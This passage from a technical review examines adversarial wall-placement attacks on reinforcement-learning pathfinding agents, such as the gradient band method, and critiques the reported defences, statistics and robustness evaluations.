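For the first, each cell has an arrow pointing in the direction with the highest Q-value. A cell lies on a boundary line if its arrow differs from that of at least one of its four neighbours. Bai and colleagues also compute $\Delta Q = |Q_{\text{right}} - Q_{\text{down}}|$ for the cells and keep the 3% with the smallest difference, about eight cells on a 16 by 16 map. Cells that meet both conditions are suspects. The idea is plausible because a small change in either value reverses the agent's choice where two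 actions are almost tied. Comparing only right with down makes sense if the goal lies to the lower right of the start, and in the published example the highest Q-values increase in that direction.

To account for the position gradient, the second criterion tracks the highest Q-value at each point along the agent's path. Where this value changes abruptly, the line through successive values bends sharply, and the attack selects the 1% of points with the largest bends.

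On one example map, obstacles at six of seven listed points disturbed the agent. The exception had the largest $\Delta Q$ (0.70, compared with 0.02 to 0.46 for the others), which fits the first criterion, but it also had the second-largest bend, which doesn't fit the second criterion. All seven points lie on a boundary line and six of them on the agent's path, so the list includes no ordinary cell for comparison. Any obstacle directly on the path would force some change of route.

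According to the survey, the attack on DQN succeeds less often as training goes on, and with enough training the agent settles on a path despite the obstacle. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describe the obstacles as keeping the agent from learning the best solution to the maze. The attack therefore slows down an agent that is still learning the changed map, but these results don't show that a finished planner would fail on a map it had been able to learn.

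### Computing the gradient band

Chen and colleagues began with walls that they had already found to work against A3C agents. When they drew several of these walls on one map, they all lay on a common strip. They plotted the agent's value map and found that the strip followed the direction in which the value rises fastest. Their rule is therefore to put a wall across this strip, the gradient band. An algorithm called the Common Dominant Adversarial Examples Generation Method (CDG) automates the rule.

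The attacker needs the trained agent's value output $V(x,y)$ at every position, so this is a white-box attack. CDG first turns the value map upside down:

$$V_{\text{new}}(x,y) = V_{\max} - V(x,y).$$

Inverting the value surface puts the goal, which had the highest value, at the bottom of a valley. This is done only to allow the use of a standard minimisation method, since going down the inverted surface is the same as going up the original one.

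CDG then moves downhill in steps:

$$x^{k+1} = x^k - \alpha_x^k \frac{\partial V_{\text{new}}}{\partial x}, \qquad y^{k+1} = y^k - \alpha_y^k \frac{\partial V_{\text{new}}}{\partial y}.$$

At each step, it chooses the step sizes $\alpha_x^k$ and $\alpha_y^k$ to reach the lowest value available along each coordinate, and it stops when the drop falls below a threshold. Ordinary steepest descent uses one step size for both coordinates. Using two different sizes turns the step away from the gradient, so the recorded points follow the steepest direction only approximately.

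These points are scattered, and CDG fits a smooth curve through them. It chooses the coefficients of a polynomial $y = a_0 + a_1 x + \ldots + a_m x^m$ to minimise the sum of squared vertical distances

$$R^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ y_i - (a_0 + a_1 x_i + \ldots + a_m x_i^m) \big]^2 .$$

A polynomial of this form has only one $y$ for each $x$, so it suits a route that runs steadily across the map but can't follow one that doubles back or goes straight up a corridor. On maps with long dead ends, the curve may cut through obstacles that the agent has to go round.

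Next, CDG widens the curve into a band. For every point on the edge of an obstacle, it finds the closest point on the curve, where the line between the two meets the curve at a right angle. It then shifts one copy of the curve up by $U$ to pass through the nearest obstacle point above, and another down by $L$ to pass through the nearest one below. These copies form the edges of the band. If only one side has obstacles, CDG computes the shifts that would take the curve through two corners of the map and uses the smaller one for the other edge.

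Finally, for each horizontal and vertical grid line, CDG produces a changed map in which the part of the line inside the band becomes a wall. Chen and colleagues count $2(N-1)$ candidates for an $N$ by $N$ map, or 18 on the smallest maps in their test and 198 on the largest. On the open three-by-three grid used earlier, the steepest climb from the start runs along the middle row, and the wall in the centre cell blocks it.

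A wall that spans the band usually leaves gaps, because most obstacles lie farther from the curve than the one or two that set the band's width. But at the narrowest place, the wall could join two obstacles and close a passage. Where the band reaches towards the edge of the map, a wall could nearly seal off one side. The algorithm never checks that a route to the goal remains, so the exact check described earlier would be worth running on every candidate.

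The phrase "where the value rises fastest" can mean either the direction of steepest rise at a given point or the place where the rise is steepest. The band follows the direction of steepest rise at each point, and CDG puts walls in each part of the band, whether the value rises gently or sharply there.

### The reported success rates

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on square maps of ten sizes, from 10 to 100 cells per side, and say they generated 1,000 random maps of each size. For each map, an agent trained on the original version tried to reach the goal on the changed versions. A wall counted as a success if the agent arrived late or not at all. The success rate for a map is the share of its candidate walls that succeeded, and they describe the published rate for each size as the average over its 1,000 maps.

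These averages range from 91.91% on the largest maps to 96.59% on maps of 20 by 20 cells. Ilahi and colleagues give the lower figure as 99.91%. This is probably a one-digit copying error, since both the original paper and the 2019 survey by the same group have 91.91%.

Oddly, the average success rate reported for 10 by 10 maps, 94.44%, is exactly the rate for a single map where 17 of 18 candidates succeed. The last column below shows where the same thing happens at other sizes. This comparison is calculated from the published figures, and Chen and colleagues do not discuss it.

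| Side of map | Candidates per map | Reported average | Matching result on one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 94.44% | 17 of 18 |
| 20 | 38 | 96.59% | None |
| 30 | 58 | 94.83% | 55 of 58 |
| 40 | 78 | 95.15% | None |
| 50 | 98 | 94.90% | 93 of 98 |
| 60 | 118 | 93.22% | 110 of 118 |
| 70 | 138 | 93.48% | 129 of 138 |
| 80 | 158 | 92.77% | None |
| 90 | 178 | 92.70% | 165 of 178 |
| 100 | 198 | 91.91% | None (182 of 198 would be 91.92%) |

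Six of the ten averages match a whole number of successes on one map, and a seventh misses by a hundredth of a percentage point. Averages over 1,000 different maps would be unlikely to match so often. At the smallest size, such an average would combine 18,000 results, and 94.44% would require either 16,999 or 17,000 successes, though thousands of other totals are possible. If every two-decimal percentage were equally likely, one would expect about 0.1 matches in the whole table.

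This doesn't prove an error. Whole-number fractions would be normal if the table gave the median map of each size instead of the average, or if it used one representative map per size. Neither explanation accounts for the figures at 20, 40 and 80 cells, and Chen and colleagues also plot results for what they describe as 1,000 samples of each size. But the amount of evidence behind the percentages is uncertain. The test covered 1.08 million walls if it used 1,000 maps per size, but only 1,080 if it used one.

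The computing time raises the same uncertainty. The paper lists a single desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. At the published rates, 1.08 million walls would include about 1.01 million successful attacks. If each took 30 seconds of real time, the threshold inferred earlier from the paper's table, running those attacks alone would take about 350 days in sequence. Running several at once would shorten this, and the recorded seconds may be simulated time, so the estimate only justifies asking for the raw results.

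### Why walls near the start and goal fail

Chen and colleagues found that the walls that hadn't worked were close to the start or the goal, but they don't explain why. The agent's training probably explains it. Every attempt begins at the start, so the agent has visited the cells there many times and has probably learned how to proceed from most of them. It also passes through the cells around the goal at the end of every successful attempt, and the goal's reward reaches those cells first. If a wall forces the agent off its usual path in either place, the agent is still in familiar cells. In the middle of the map, a few steps to the side may take it to cells it has hardly visited.

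The attack on VINs included a similar rule, that obstacles close to the goal are less likely to change the path. A VIN computes its values from the map it is given, so unfamiliar ground can't fully explain this rule. When the agent is near the goal, a VIN also needs few rounds of value iteration to carry the reward to it, and there is little path left to disrupt.

The published rates imply one failed wall per map at 10 by 10, five at 50 by 50 and about sixteen at 100 by 100. The number would stay about the same if walls failed only within a fixed distance of the start and goal, so either the resistant areas grow with the map or some of the failures on large maps have another cause.

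Chen and colleagues say they found only two failed walls on the 20 by 20 maps, but their reported rate over 1,000 maps implies about 1,300 failures. They may mean two on the map they show, which would make 36 successes out of 38, or 94.74%.

Walls fail in two places, and one of them is right beside the goal, where the value map should be steepest. With the discounting used in the small grid, each step towards the goal raises the value more than the one before. The first step from the start adds 0.09 and the second adds 0.1. The A3C agents' learned values may not follow this pattern exactly, but the failures beside the goal suggest that a wall's success depends little on how steep the value map is at that point.

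### Whether the weakness belongs to the band

Each A3C agent in the test had trained only on the clean version of the map used to attack it. It may have failed on the changed version because the gradient band is a special weak spot, as Chen and colleagues propose. Or it may have memorised one route through the map, in which case almost any change that interrupts the route would defeat it.

Chen and colleagues found that the walls that had worked lay on the band, but this doesn't show that walls elsewhere would have failed. Their baseline methods test the defence, not the placement, so there are no success rates for other placements to compare with the published ones. An agent that gets lost after 94% of band walls might get lost just as often after walls placed elsewhere.

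The agent doesn't fail on every unfamiliar map. In one published example, it still reached its goal in 8 seconds on a changed 20 by 20 map. Walls near the start and goal also failed as attacks, so the second explanation should apply only when the wall pushes the agent onto ground it hasn't learned. The DQN result fits this narrower explanation too, because an agent that could keep training on the changed map eventually found its way.

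One control is to add walls of the same length at random positions, after checking with an exact planner that a route remains. If these walls defeated the agent much less often than the band walls, that would show that placement matters, but the comparison would favour the band for the uninteresting reason that its walls are much more likely to be in the agent's way. The agent senses only its immediate surroundings, so a wall it never reaches can't affect it, and on a 100 by 100 map it will often never reach a random wall. The band follows the climb in value towards the goal, which is roughly where a trained agent goes.

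A better control would therefore use only walls that cross the agent's usual route, with the same length and distance from the start as the band walls. Some would lie across the band and others where the route leaves it. If both kinds worked equally well, the attacker could watch where the robot goes and put a wall there, without needing the value map, the polynomial or white-box access. If the band walls did clearly better, the attacker would be getting useful information from the position gradient that isn't available from the route alone.

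Another experiment would keep the same walls but train the agents on thousands of different layouts, so that a new wall across a route would no longer be unfamiliar. If walls in the band still defeated these agents more often than equal walls elsewhere on the route, the band itself would be a weak point. If the attack's success rate collapsed, most of the original 92% to 97% would be a result of training on one map. Testing the original agents on new random maps with no added wall would take even less work, and would show how often they fail without an attack.

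Of the early targets, VINs are the least open to the objection, because they are designed to plan on maps they haven't seen. Obstacles worked less reliably in the VIN tests, judging by the 36.7% that Wang and colleagues counted. This is consistent with training on a single map explaining much of the A3C result, but the comparison is weak because the VIN tests used single obstacles, the A3C tests used whole walls, and the two define success differently.

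Later surveys, including *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), list the A3C attack among the early work on path finding. No published follow-up appears to have compared walls in the gradient band with equal walls elsewhere. The reported rates therefore show that these agents often fail when a wall interrupts a memorised route, but not whether placing the wall in the gradient band contributes to the failures.

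## Training on one adversarial map to resist the rest

An agent that fails because a wall forces it into parts of the map it has never learned can be trained on those parts. In 2018, Chen and colleagues proposed gradient band-based adversarial training, in which they retrained each A3C agent on a single adversarial map. They reported that the agent could then handle nearly all the other adversarial maps made from the same original, a result they call "1:N" immunity.

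The "gradient" in the method's name refers only to where the walls stand, which is across the gradient band. The retraining is ordinary reinforcement learning on a map that contains one of these walls, with no gradient penalty and no change to the network's design. Ilahi and colleagues' survey calls the technique "gradient-based" and gives its score as a precision in "detecting adversarial samples", but the retrained agent doesn't detect anything and can only succeed or fail at reaching the goal in time.

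### One wall out of many

For each map, Chen and colleagues go through four steps:

1. They generate candidate maps, each with one wall across the band of the agent that trained on the clean map.
2. They run that agent on every candidate and keep the maps on which it arrives late or not at all.
3. They pick one of these maps at random and retrain the agent on it.
4. They run the retrained agent on the remaining maps and count how many still defeat it.

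The last step gives the immune precision:

$$\text{immune precision} = \frac{I_{\text{success}}}{N_{\text{success}}},$$

where $N_{\text{success}}$ is the number of candidates that defeated the original agent and $I_{\text{success}}$ is the number of those that no longer defeat the retrained one. To pass a test map, the agent has to reach the goal within the same time threshold as before.

Ilahi and colleagues describe adversarial training as mixing adversarial examples with legitimate ones. Chen and colleagues instead describe a training set of one changed map, apparently without the clean one. They don't say whether retraining continues from the old weights or starts afresh. An agent that continues from the old weights may keep much of what it learned on the clean map, but one that starts afresh has never trained on the map without the wall.

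### Why one wall might protect against many

The candidates for a map are similar because each adds a straight wall across the same band of the same layout. Neighbouring candidates differ by a shift of one cell, so an agent that can get round a wall in column 40 has already learned most of what it needs for a wall in column 41.

Another possible explanation is that the training wall pushes the agent onto a new route that leaves the band early and runs along the edge of the map. The other candidate walls also end at the edges of the band, so the new route would avoid many of them. The agent would then have moved away from the places where Chen and colleagues put walls, which they had worked out from the old agent's value map, without learning anything about getting round walls.

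Both explanations predict a high immune precision, but they differ on what happens when a new wall crosses the new route. An agent that has learned a general skill should cope, while one that has only changed its route may not. The published results don't distinguish between the two explanations, but a plot of the agent's paths before and after retraining would help considerably.

Either way, the "N" in "1:N" is a short list of walls fixed in advance, at most 198 on the largest maps. Researchers have sought much broader immunity for image classifiers. The 2019 survey by Chen and colleagues cites a 2017 finding by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that new adversarial examples can fool an image classifier no matter how many it has already been trained on.

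### Immune precision by map size

Chen and colleagues report an immune precision for each of ten map sizes and describe it as the average over 1,000 maps. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Side of map | Immune precision | Matching result on one map |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.64% | None |
| 20 | 97.22% | 35 of 36 |
| 30 | 96.36% | 53 of 55 |
| 40 | 95.67% | None |
| 50 | 95.70% | 89 of 93 |
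| 60 | 94.55% | 104 of 110 |
| 70 | 93.02% | 120 of 129 |
| 80 | 94.17% | None |
| 90 | 94.05% | None |
| 100 | 93.89% | None |

Protection declines from about 99% to 94% as maps grow. We would expect this under either explanation, because a single wall covers a smaller part of a larger map.

The abstract and conclusion give 93.89% as the lowest immune precision, but the table lists 93.02% for maps of 70 by 70 cells. The table's figure is the one to quote, although the difference is under one percentage point and does not affect the general claim.

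The whole-number matches matter more. The attack success rates had six, which imply that 17, 55, 93, 110, 129 and 165 walls defeated the original agent at the corresponding sizes. For four of the six, the immune precision equals a whole number divided by the same count. Chance alone would produce about 0.06 such matches on average.

The published figure of 97.22% for 20 by 20 maps also fits, by a different calculation. Two of the 38 walls failed against the original agent, leaving 36. Chen and colleagues report that one wall still defeated the retrained agent, which therefore succeeded against 35 of the 36.

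At about half the sizes, the "average over 1,000 maps" looks like the result for one map. A median could also be a whole-number fraction, but then the two columns would have no particular reason to share a count. If the figures come from single maps, the 97.22% reflects one failure and the 93.02% reflects nine.

The matches also suggest that Chen and colleagues count the training map as one of the successes, although their procedure excludes it from the test. Leaving it out changes the result only slightly, from 53 of 55 to 52 of 54, or 96.30%.

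### The comparison with two other defences

Chen and colleagues compare their method with ordinary adversarial training on many maps and with gradient regularisation, the penalty on the input gradient that Ross and Doshi-Velez revived. They report an immune precision of 95.50% for their method, 96.54% for ordinary adversarial training and 83.67% for gradient regularisation.

These three numbers accompany a graph of immune precision against map size. Each summarises a whole curve, but the text doesn't include the method used to calculate it. The 95.50% is presumably an average, since it doesn't match the value at any of the ten sizes, but the plain average of the ten published values is 95.33%. Weighting by the number of walls would lower the average further, because the largest maps have some of the lowest values.

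One wrong entry could explain both this gap and the error in the abstract. If the value for 70 by 70 maps were 94.75%, the average would be 95.50% and the minimum 93.89%. But 93.02% is exactly 120 out of 129, which would be a strange coincidence for a misprint. The baselines can't be checked this way because Chen and colleagues show their results by size only as curves.

The single-map method fails against 4.50% of walls and ordinary training against 3.46%, so the gap between 95.50% and 96.54% amounts to about 30% more failures. Chen and colleagues don't say how many adversarial maps the ordinary training used, or whether the test maps were among them. If they were, the 96.54% partly reflects the agent's memory of its training maps, and the comparison is unfair to the single-map method.

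The result for gradient regularisation is the most surprising of the three, because the penalty is poorly suited to defending against added walls. Chen and colleagues don't say which maps the regularised agent trained on. If it trained only on the clean map, then it resisted about 84% of the walls that had defeated another agent, despite having trained on none of them.

An agent's score on these test maps could rise without any real protection. The test includes only maps on which the original agent failed, so that agent scores 0% by construction. Another agent with slightly different habits will fail on a slightly different set of walls, and its score can only go up from 0%. The missing control is a second agent trained on the clean map from a new random start, with no defence. If it also scored around 80%, the adversarial map would account for only about 15 of the 95.50 points.

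### The saving in training time

Chen and colleagues accept that their method protects slightly less well than ordinary adversarial training, but they consider it the best of the three because it is much faster. The times below are theirs, in seconds.

| Side of map | Ordinary adversarial training | Training on one map | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 984.30 | 256.13 | 3.84 |
| 20 | 2,832.21 | 501.40 | 5.65 |
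| 30 | 4,248.63 | 547.50 | 7.76 |
| 40 | 7,162.80 | 705.28 | 10.16 |
| 50 | 7,818.12 | 769.52 | 10.16 |
| 60 | 11,624.28 | 925.53 | 12.56 |
| 70 | 14,686.98 | 981.75 | 14.96 |
| 80 | 19,803.42 | 1,140.75 | 17.36 |
| 90 | 25,727.52 | 1,302.00 | 19.76 |
| 100 | 32,259.42 | 1,455.75 | 22.16 |

On the largest maps, the choice is between nine hours of extra training and 24 minutes. For a robot that works in one warehouse for years, the longer training is worthwhile because it stops a few more attacks. Saving that time matters more if the layout changes every week, since every new layout needs its own retraining.

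Training on one map is faster than training on many, as expected, but the size of the saving is hard to trust because the ratios between the reported times are so regular. For the four largest sizes, multiplying the single-map training time by 14.96, 17.36, 19.76 and 22.16 gives the ordinary training time to the hundredth of a second. The multiplier rises by exactly 2.40 at each step. The same pattern holds at 50 and 60 cells if the shorter time is rounded to the nearest half second.

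Separately timed training runs would not produce this pattern. It would arise if Chen and colleagues had calculated the longer times from the shorter ones, for instance by multiplying the time for one map by an assumed amount of extra work, but they say they recorded both. Until someone publishes independent timings, the ratios are better treated as estimates than measurements.

Ordinary adversarial training on one map of each size takes about 35 hours in total. On 1,000 maps of each size, it would take four years on the single desktop computer that the paper lists, but A3C was only two years old in 2018. Either much of the training ran on other machines or the comparison used far fewer maps.

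### Where the protection fails

One wall on the 20 by 20 map and three on the 40 by 40 map still caused the retrained agents to fail. Chen and colleagues found that most of these walls were in parts of the gradient band that already had many obstacles.

They don't explain this, but there are at least two possible reasons. Adding a wall in a crowded part of the map may leave only a long way round, in which case the failure would not be evidence against the defence. Alternatively, a good route may remain, but each crowded area has its own dead ends, so training in one part of the map helps little in another. Running an exact planner on the same maps could show whether a good route remains.

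The choice of training wall might matter too, since the agent may learn less from a wall in open ground than from one among obstacles. Chen and colleagues pick the wall at random and don't break down their results by its position. Retraining the agent separately on each successful wall, then testing each version on all the other walls, would show which walls protect best and how quickly protection declines with distance. On a 10 by 10 map this would take about 17 retraining runs, or a little over an hour at the published speed.

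The test has no walls close to the start or goal. Such walls rarely made the original agent fail, so they never entered the set from which Chen and colleagues drew the training and test maps. The retrained agent may have become worse at handling them, and immune precision would not show it.

### Clean maps, repeated runs and other layouts

Chen and colleagues do not report how the retrained agent performs on the original map. This is a serious omission, because usually no attacker has added a wall. On the three-by-three grid, an agent that has learned to go round the centre takes four moves instead of two. On a larger map, an agent that senses only its immediate surroundings can't see whether there is a wall several cells ahead, so it may keep taking the detour when the wall is gone.

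Other learned controllers have varied in how well they perform without an adversary after adversarial training, so this clean performance has to be measured in each case. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes turbine controllers trained in rounds against adversaries. Under one training scheme, the ninth-round controller had effectively lost the ability to operate without an adversary. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), a driving agent trained on a graded sequence of generated dangerous scenarios. On recordings of normal traffic, it earned a higher reward and completed more of its route than agents trained with other methods.

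Chen and colleagues also do not report how much the results vary when the same training is repeated. The spread they plot is across maps. A3C's parallel copies update the weights in no fixed order, so two training runs can produce different agents even with identical settings.

In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained a shared policy for four robots on 8 by 8 grids. The attacker slightly alters what each robot observes but doesn't change the map, so the results don't directly measure the effect of added walls. The unprotected policy brought 95.8% of robots to their goals on clean observations and 2.5% under the worst of the attacks.

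Ahmed then trained the policy on altered observations and penalised it for changing its action when the input changed slightly. This raised the worst-case figure to 59.2%, with 96.7% on clean observations. Further training rewarded the policy for keeping the same action under random noise, and gave 77.5% in the worst case and 95.0% on clean observations. Across three runs of this last stage, the worst-case result varied by about 6 percentage points either way. If the 2018 agents varied a quarter as much, the one-point gap between single-map and ordinary adversarial training could be due to chance.

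The third missing measurement is transfer to other maps. Each retrained agent faced only variants of its training map, so the claim of "generalized" immunity covers only other walls on the same layout. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the immunity would extend much further. Each navigation policy trained on maps from a single generator failed on at least one unfamiliar type of layout. The policy trained on mazes, for instance, circled the goal without settling on it. A policy trained on all four types of layout succeeded on all four.

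*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) describes something like a modern version of the 2018 idea. The method finds a weakness in a navigation agent, generates environments that target it, and continues training on a mixture of these and the original ones. It also includes a control that the 2018 experiment lacked, in which the same agent gets extra training on randomly chosen environments. One agent that had trouble when its target was hard to see improved from 82.1% success to 85.4% with the targeted environments but only to 82.3% with the random ones, so the choice of environment made a difference in that case. Chen and colleagues never retrained an agent on a wall placed outside the gradient band, so their 2018 experiment doesn't show whether choosing the band made a difference.

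### Later uses of the method

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the defence. Ilahi and colleagues describe it in their survey without testing it.

The only later use of the gradient band found for this report is another attack, from largely the same group. In *Adversarial retraining attack of asynchronous advantage actor‐critic based pathfinding*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) consider a planner that retrains itself after a failure until it finds a way through. An attacker can trigger lengthy retraining by adding one short wall across the band. The attack succeeded 95% of the time, with walls averaging 2.95 units in length.

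A robot that stops to relearn its map is out of service until the training ends, which by the 2018 timings takes between four and 24 minutes even with a single map. An attacker who can keep moving the wall can therefore keep the robot out of service even if the retraining succeeds every time.

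## Whether a defence survives an attacker who knows it

An attacker who can move a wall after each retraining has no reason to leave it where the robot has learned to get round it. Chen and colleagues tested their retrained agents only on walls generated earlier from the original agents' value maps. The retrained agents got round most of those walls, but the paper's claim of "generalized attack immunity" is much broader than that result.

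### From stored walls to immunity

Written out in full, the argument for immunity looks like this:

1. The retrained agent reaches its goal in time on 93% to 99% of the stored adversarial maps.
2. Those maps are typical of what an attacker would try.
3. The attacker doesn't adjust to the retrained agent.
4. The agent has learned to get round obstacles in general, not just straight walls across one band.
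5. Therefore the agent is immune to added obstacles.

Only the percentages come from the experiment. Everything between them and the conclusion is assumed.

The stored maps are a narrow sample because each adds a single straight wall. An attacker who leaves two pallets in a warehouse aisle may also create an adversarial map, but it will look nothing like those in the test.

The walls were also out of date by the time the retrained agent met them, because retraining changes the value map that the wall-generating algorithm, CDG, relies on. The adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues describe recomputes the attack as the weights $\theta$ change, but Chen and colleagues compute it once, for the original weights $\theta_0$. If $w$ is an added wall and $W(\theta)$ is the set of walls that CDG generates for an agent with weights $\theta$, the two procedures are

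$$\min_\theta \max_w L(\theta, \mathcal{M}+w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\theta L(\theta, \mathcal{M}+w_0), \quad w_0 \in W(\theta_0).$$

The second gives no reason to expect low loss on $W(\theta)$, the walls that an attacker would generate for the new agent.

The agent could have passed the test by learning only to follow a flat wall sideways until it ends. This habit fails in a U-shaped pocket that opens towards the agent, because following the back wall leads into a corner. To get out, the agent has to move away from the goal.

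### Attacking the retrained agent again

Chen and colleagues had everything they needed to test an attacker who adapts to the defence. They could have read the retrained agent's value output at every free cell of the clean map, run CDG on these values to get a new band, and generated a new set of $2(N-1)$ walls. After an exact planner has removed any wall that seals off the goal, the original and retrained agents should each be tested on both the old and new sets. The table gives the share of walls that defeat each agent.

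| Agent | Walls from the original agent's band | Walls from the retrained agent's band |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.91% to 96.59% | Not reported |
| Retrained | 1.36% to 6.98% | Not reported |

The figures for the retrained agent are 100% minus the immune precision, so they cover only walls that had defeated the original agent.

If the retrained agent failed about 95% of the time on the new walls, retraining would only have moved the weakness to another part of the map. A failure rate of around 5% would make the claim of immunity much stronger. The original agent's result on the new walls is a control that would show whether they are hard for any undefended agent or only for the agent whose value map was used to generate them.

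On a 20 by 20 map, this means 38 new walls. Retraining took about eight minutes, and testing one agent on these walls would take another 38 at a minute per attempt.

An intermediate rate would call for more rounds, each with a new band and another retraining. The rate might fall each time, or the weakness might keep moving. Either way, the extra rounds would remove the method's main advantage, its speed. According to the published times, six rounds on a 20 by 20 map take longer than ordinary adversarial training.

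The new attack could also fail because CDG reads the agent's value output, while the agent acts on its policy output. Retraining might leave the value map flat or misleading but the policy still easy to fool, and CDG would then put the new band in the wrong place. A search that doesn't use the value map avoids this problem. For straight walls of three cells, there are at most $2N(N-2)$ positions to try, which is 160 on a 10 by 10 map and 720 on a 20 by 20 map. At a minute per attempt, the larger search takes at most 12 hours.

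The same tests should include other shapes with the same number of blocked cells, such as L-shaped corners, U-shaped pockets and pairs of short walls with offset gaps. At least one shape should be absent from training.

Finally, the agent should face new layouts, both with and without an added obstacle. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) trained agents on video games with generated levels, then attacked them by slightly changing the pixels on the screen. In one game, FruitBot, the defence also protected an agent on a wider range of levels than it had trained on. The defended agent averaged 24.23 under attack on its training levels and 21.63 on the wider range, while an undefended agent scored below zero on both.

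In the other game, Jumper, one defended agent averaged 4.57 on the wider range of levels without an attack and 4.41 under a strong attack. The attack did little because the agent was already playing badly compared with its score of 8.67 on the training levels, so the small drop is not evidence of strong resistance.

### When a defence hides the gradient

Some defences make a gradient attack fail without making the network more robust. This is called gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. The harmful inputs still exist, but following the input gradient no longer leads to them.

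Suppose an agent chooses between two actions by comparing their scores, and the better action leads by $z = 1$. An attacker tries to raise the loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which grows as the lead shrinks. Now multiply both scores by 200. The agent still makes the same choice on every input, so exactly the same inputs fool it. But the slope of the loss with respect to the original lead shrinks from about 0.27 to

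$$\frac{200}{1+e^{200}} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-85},$$

which ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD follows only the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point. An attacker who knows about the scaling can undo it by dividing the scores by 200.

Input-gradient regularisation risks masking, because its penalty falls when gradients at the training inputs shrink, even if the harmful inputs are no further away. Masking can't explain how well the regularised agents did in the 2018 comparison, though, since the walls there didn't depend on the input gradient.

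Evaluators look for signs that the gradient is uninformative. If the gradient is informative, an attack with many small steps should do at least as well as one with a single large step. A white-box attack should beat one transferred from another network, and random guessing shouldn't find failures that the gradient misses. Almost every attack should succeed if the attacker may change the input without limit. Evaluators can also measure the gradients to see whether they are close to zero.

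Wu and Vorobeychik encountered the problem with DQNs that play the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. They let the attacker change every pixel of every frame by up to a fixed fraction of the brightness range. They used four attacks. The first was PGD with 30 steps, and the second took a single gradient step from a random starting point. The other two tried 1,000 random starts, with one stopping at the first start that changed the agent's action and the other picking the start that led to the worst action. The table gives scores for individual agents with changes of up to 25/255, and its last column gives the lower score from the two 1,000-start attacks.

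| Training | PGD, 30 steps | One step, one start | One step, 1,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum with bounds, run 2 | 21.0 | −20.7 | −21.0 |
| Curriculum with bounds, run 3 | 21.0 | 20.6 | −16.6 |
| One-step attacks at a single size, run 3 | −19.4 | 21.0 | −8.4 |
| Curriculum with one-step attacks, run 3 | 21.0 | 20.9 | 20.1 |

A tester who used only 30-step PGD would have given both agents trained with bounds a perfect score. A single attack step made the agent in run 2 lose nearly every point. Wu and Vorobeychik found that the gradients of a model trained this way were close to zero almost everywhere.

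By contrast, the agent trained on one-step attacks at a single size played perfectly against a one-step attack and lost badly to PGD, as did the other two agents trained the same way. Much as with the stored walls, a perfect score against the kind of attack used in training did not show how the agent would do against a better one.

Only the curriculum with one-step attacks held up against all four. It starts from an agent that already withstands changes of 3/255 and raises the limit by 1/255 at a time. Wu and Vorobeychik repeat each stage several times and start the next from the best result. In three complete runs, the lowest score under any attack at 25/255 was 20.1, but all four attacks target only the agent's next action. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train attackers that do damage over a whole game, and such an attacker might still find a weakness.

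### Raising the strength of the attack

How well a defence appears to work depends heavily on the size of the changes made to observations in the test. SA-DQN (2020) penalises an agent if small changes to its observation alter its choice of action. RADIAL-DQN (2021) calculates the range each action's score could take under small changes, then penalises overlap between the chosen action's range and the others. Wu and Vorobeychik compared both with their own training method in several games. These are the lowest average scores under their attacks in BankHeist.

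| Training | No attack | 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 1,325.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SA-DQN | 1,237.5 | 1,126.0 | 63.0 | 16.0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 581.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One-step attacks at a single size | 1,271.0 | 129.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum that skips sizes already mastered | 1,307.5 | 1,095.5 | 664.0 | 586.5 |
| Curriculum with bounds, then one-step attacks | 1,215.0 | 1,093.0 | 1,010.5 | 961.5 |

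SA-DQN appears effective at 5/255, but doubling the limit to 10/255 removes 94% of its remaining score. The curriculum agents withstand much larger attacks, although their results vary a lot between runs. The three agents whose curriculum skipped sizes scored 586.5, 470.5 and 113.0 at 15/255. The last row comes from a single agent.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, offer an explanation for why standard DQNs are so fragile. Standard training reduces the average error of the network's action values. A network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong at isolated inputs, and these can be scattered so widely that nearly every ordinary input has one within the attacker's reach. Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore trains on the largest error around each input:

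$$\sum_i \alpha_i \max_{s_\nu \in B_\epsilon(s_i)} \Big| r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_i, a') - Q(s_\nu, a_i) \Big|.$$

Here $B_\epsilon(s_i)$ contains every observation within $\epsilon$ of the true observation $s_i$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ are larger for examples with larger errors. The rest is the usual Q-learning error.

The protection again weakens against changes larger than those used in training. In RoadRunner, a CAR-DQN agent trained for changes of 1/255 scored 49,398 without an attack and 49,456 under ten-step PGD at that size, but its score fell to 28,588 at 3/255 and 15,592 at 5/255. Another agent trained for 5/255 scored 39,235 under attack at that size, but without an attack it scored 42,545, less than the first agent. RADIAL-DQN did better than CAR-DQN at the larger sizes when both had trained for 1/255, and worse when both had trained for 5/255.

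The measured strength of a defence also depends on the attack used to test it. In Pong, with perturbations of size 5/255, Li and colleagues' RADIAL-DQN agent scored a perfect 21.0 against ten-step PGD but 4.9 against an older attack, MinBest. Wu and Vorobeychik report −17.7 for a RADIAL-DQN agent against 30-step PGD at the same perturbation size. They used a separately trained agent, so the extra steps may not explain the whole gap. Still, a score against one attack is weak evidence of how an agent would perform in the worst case.

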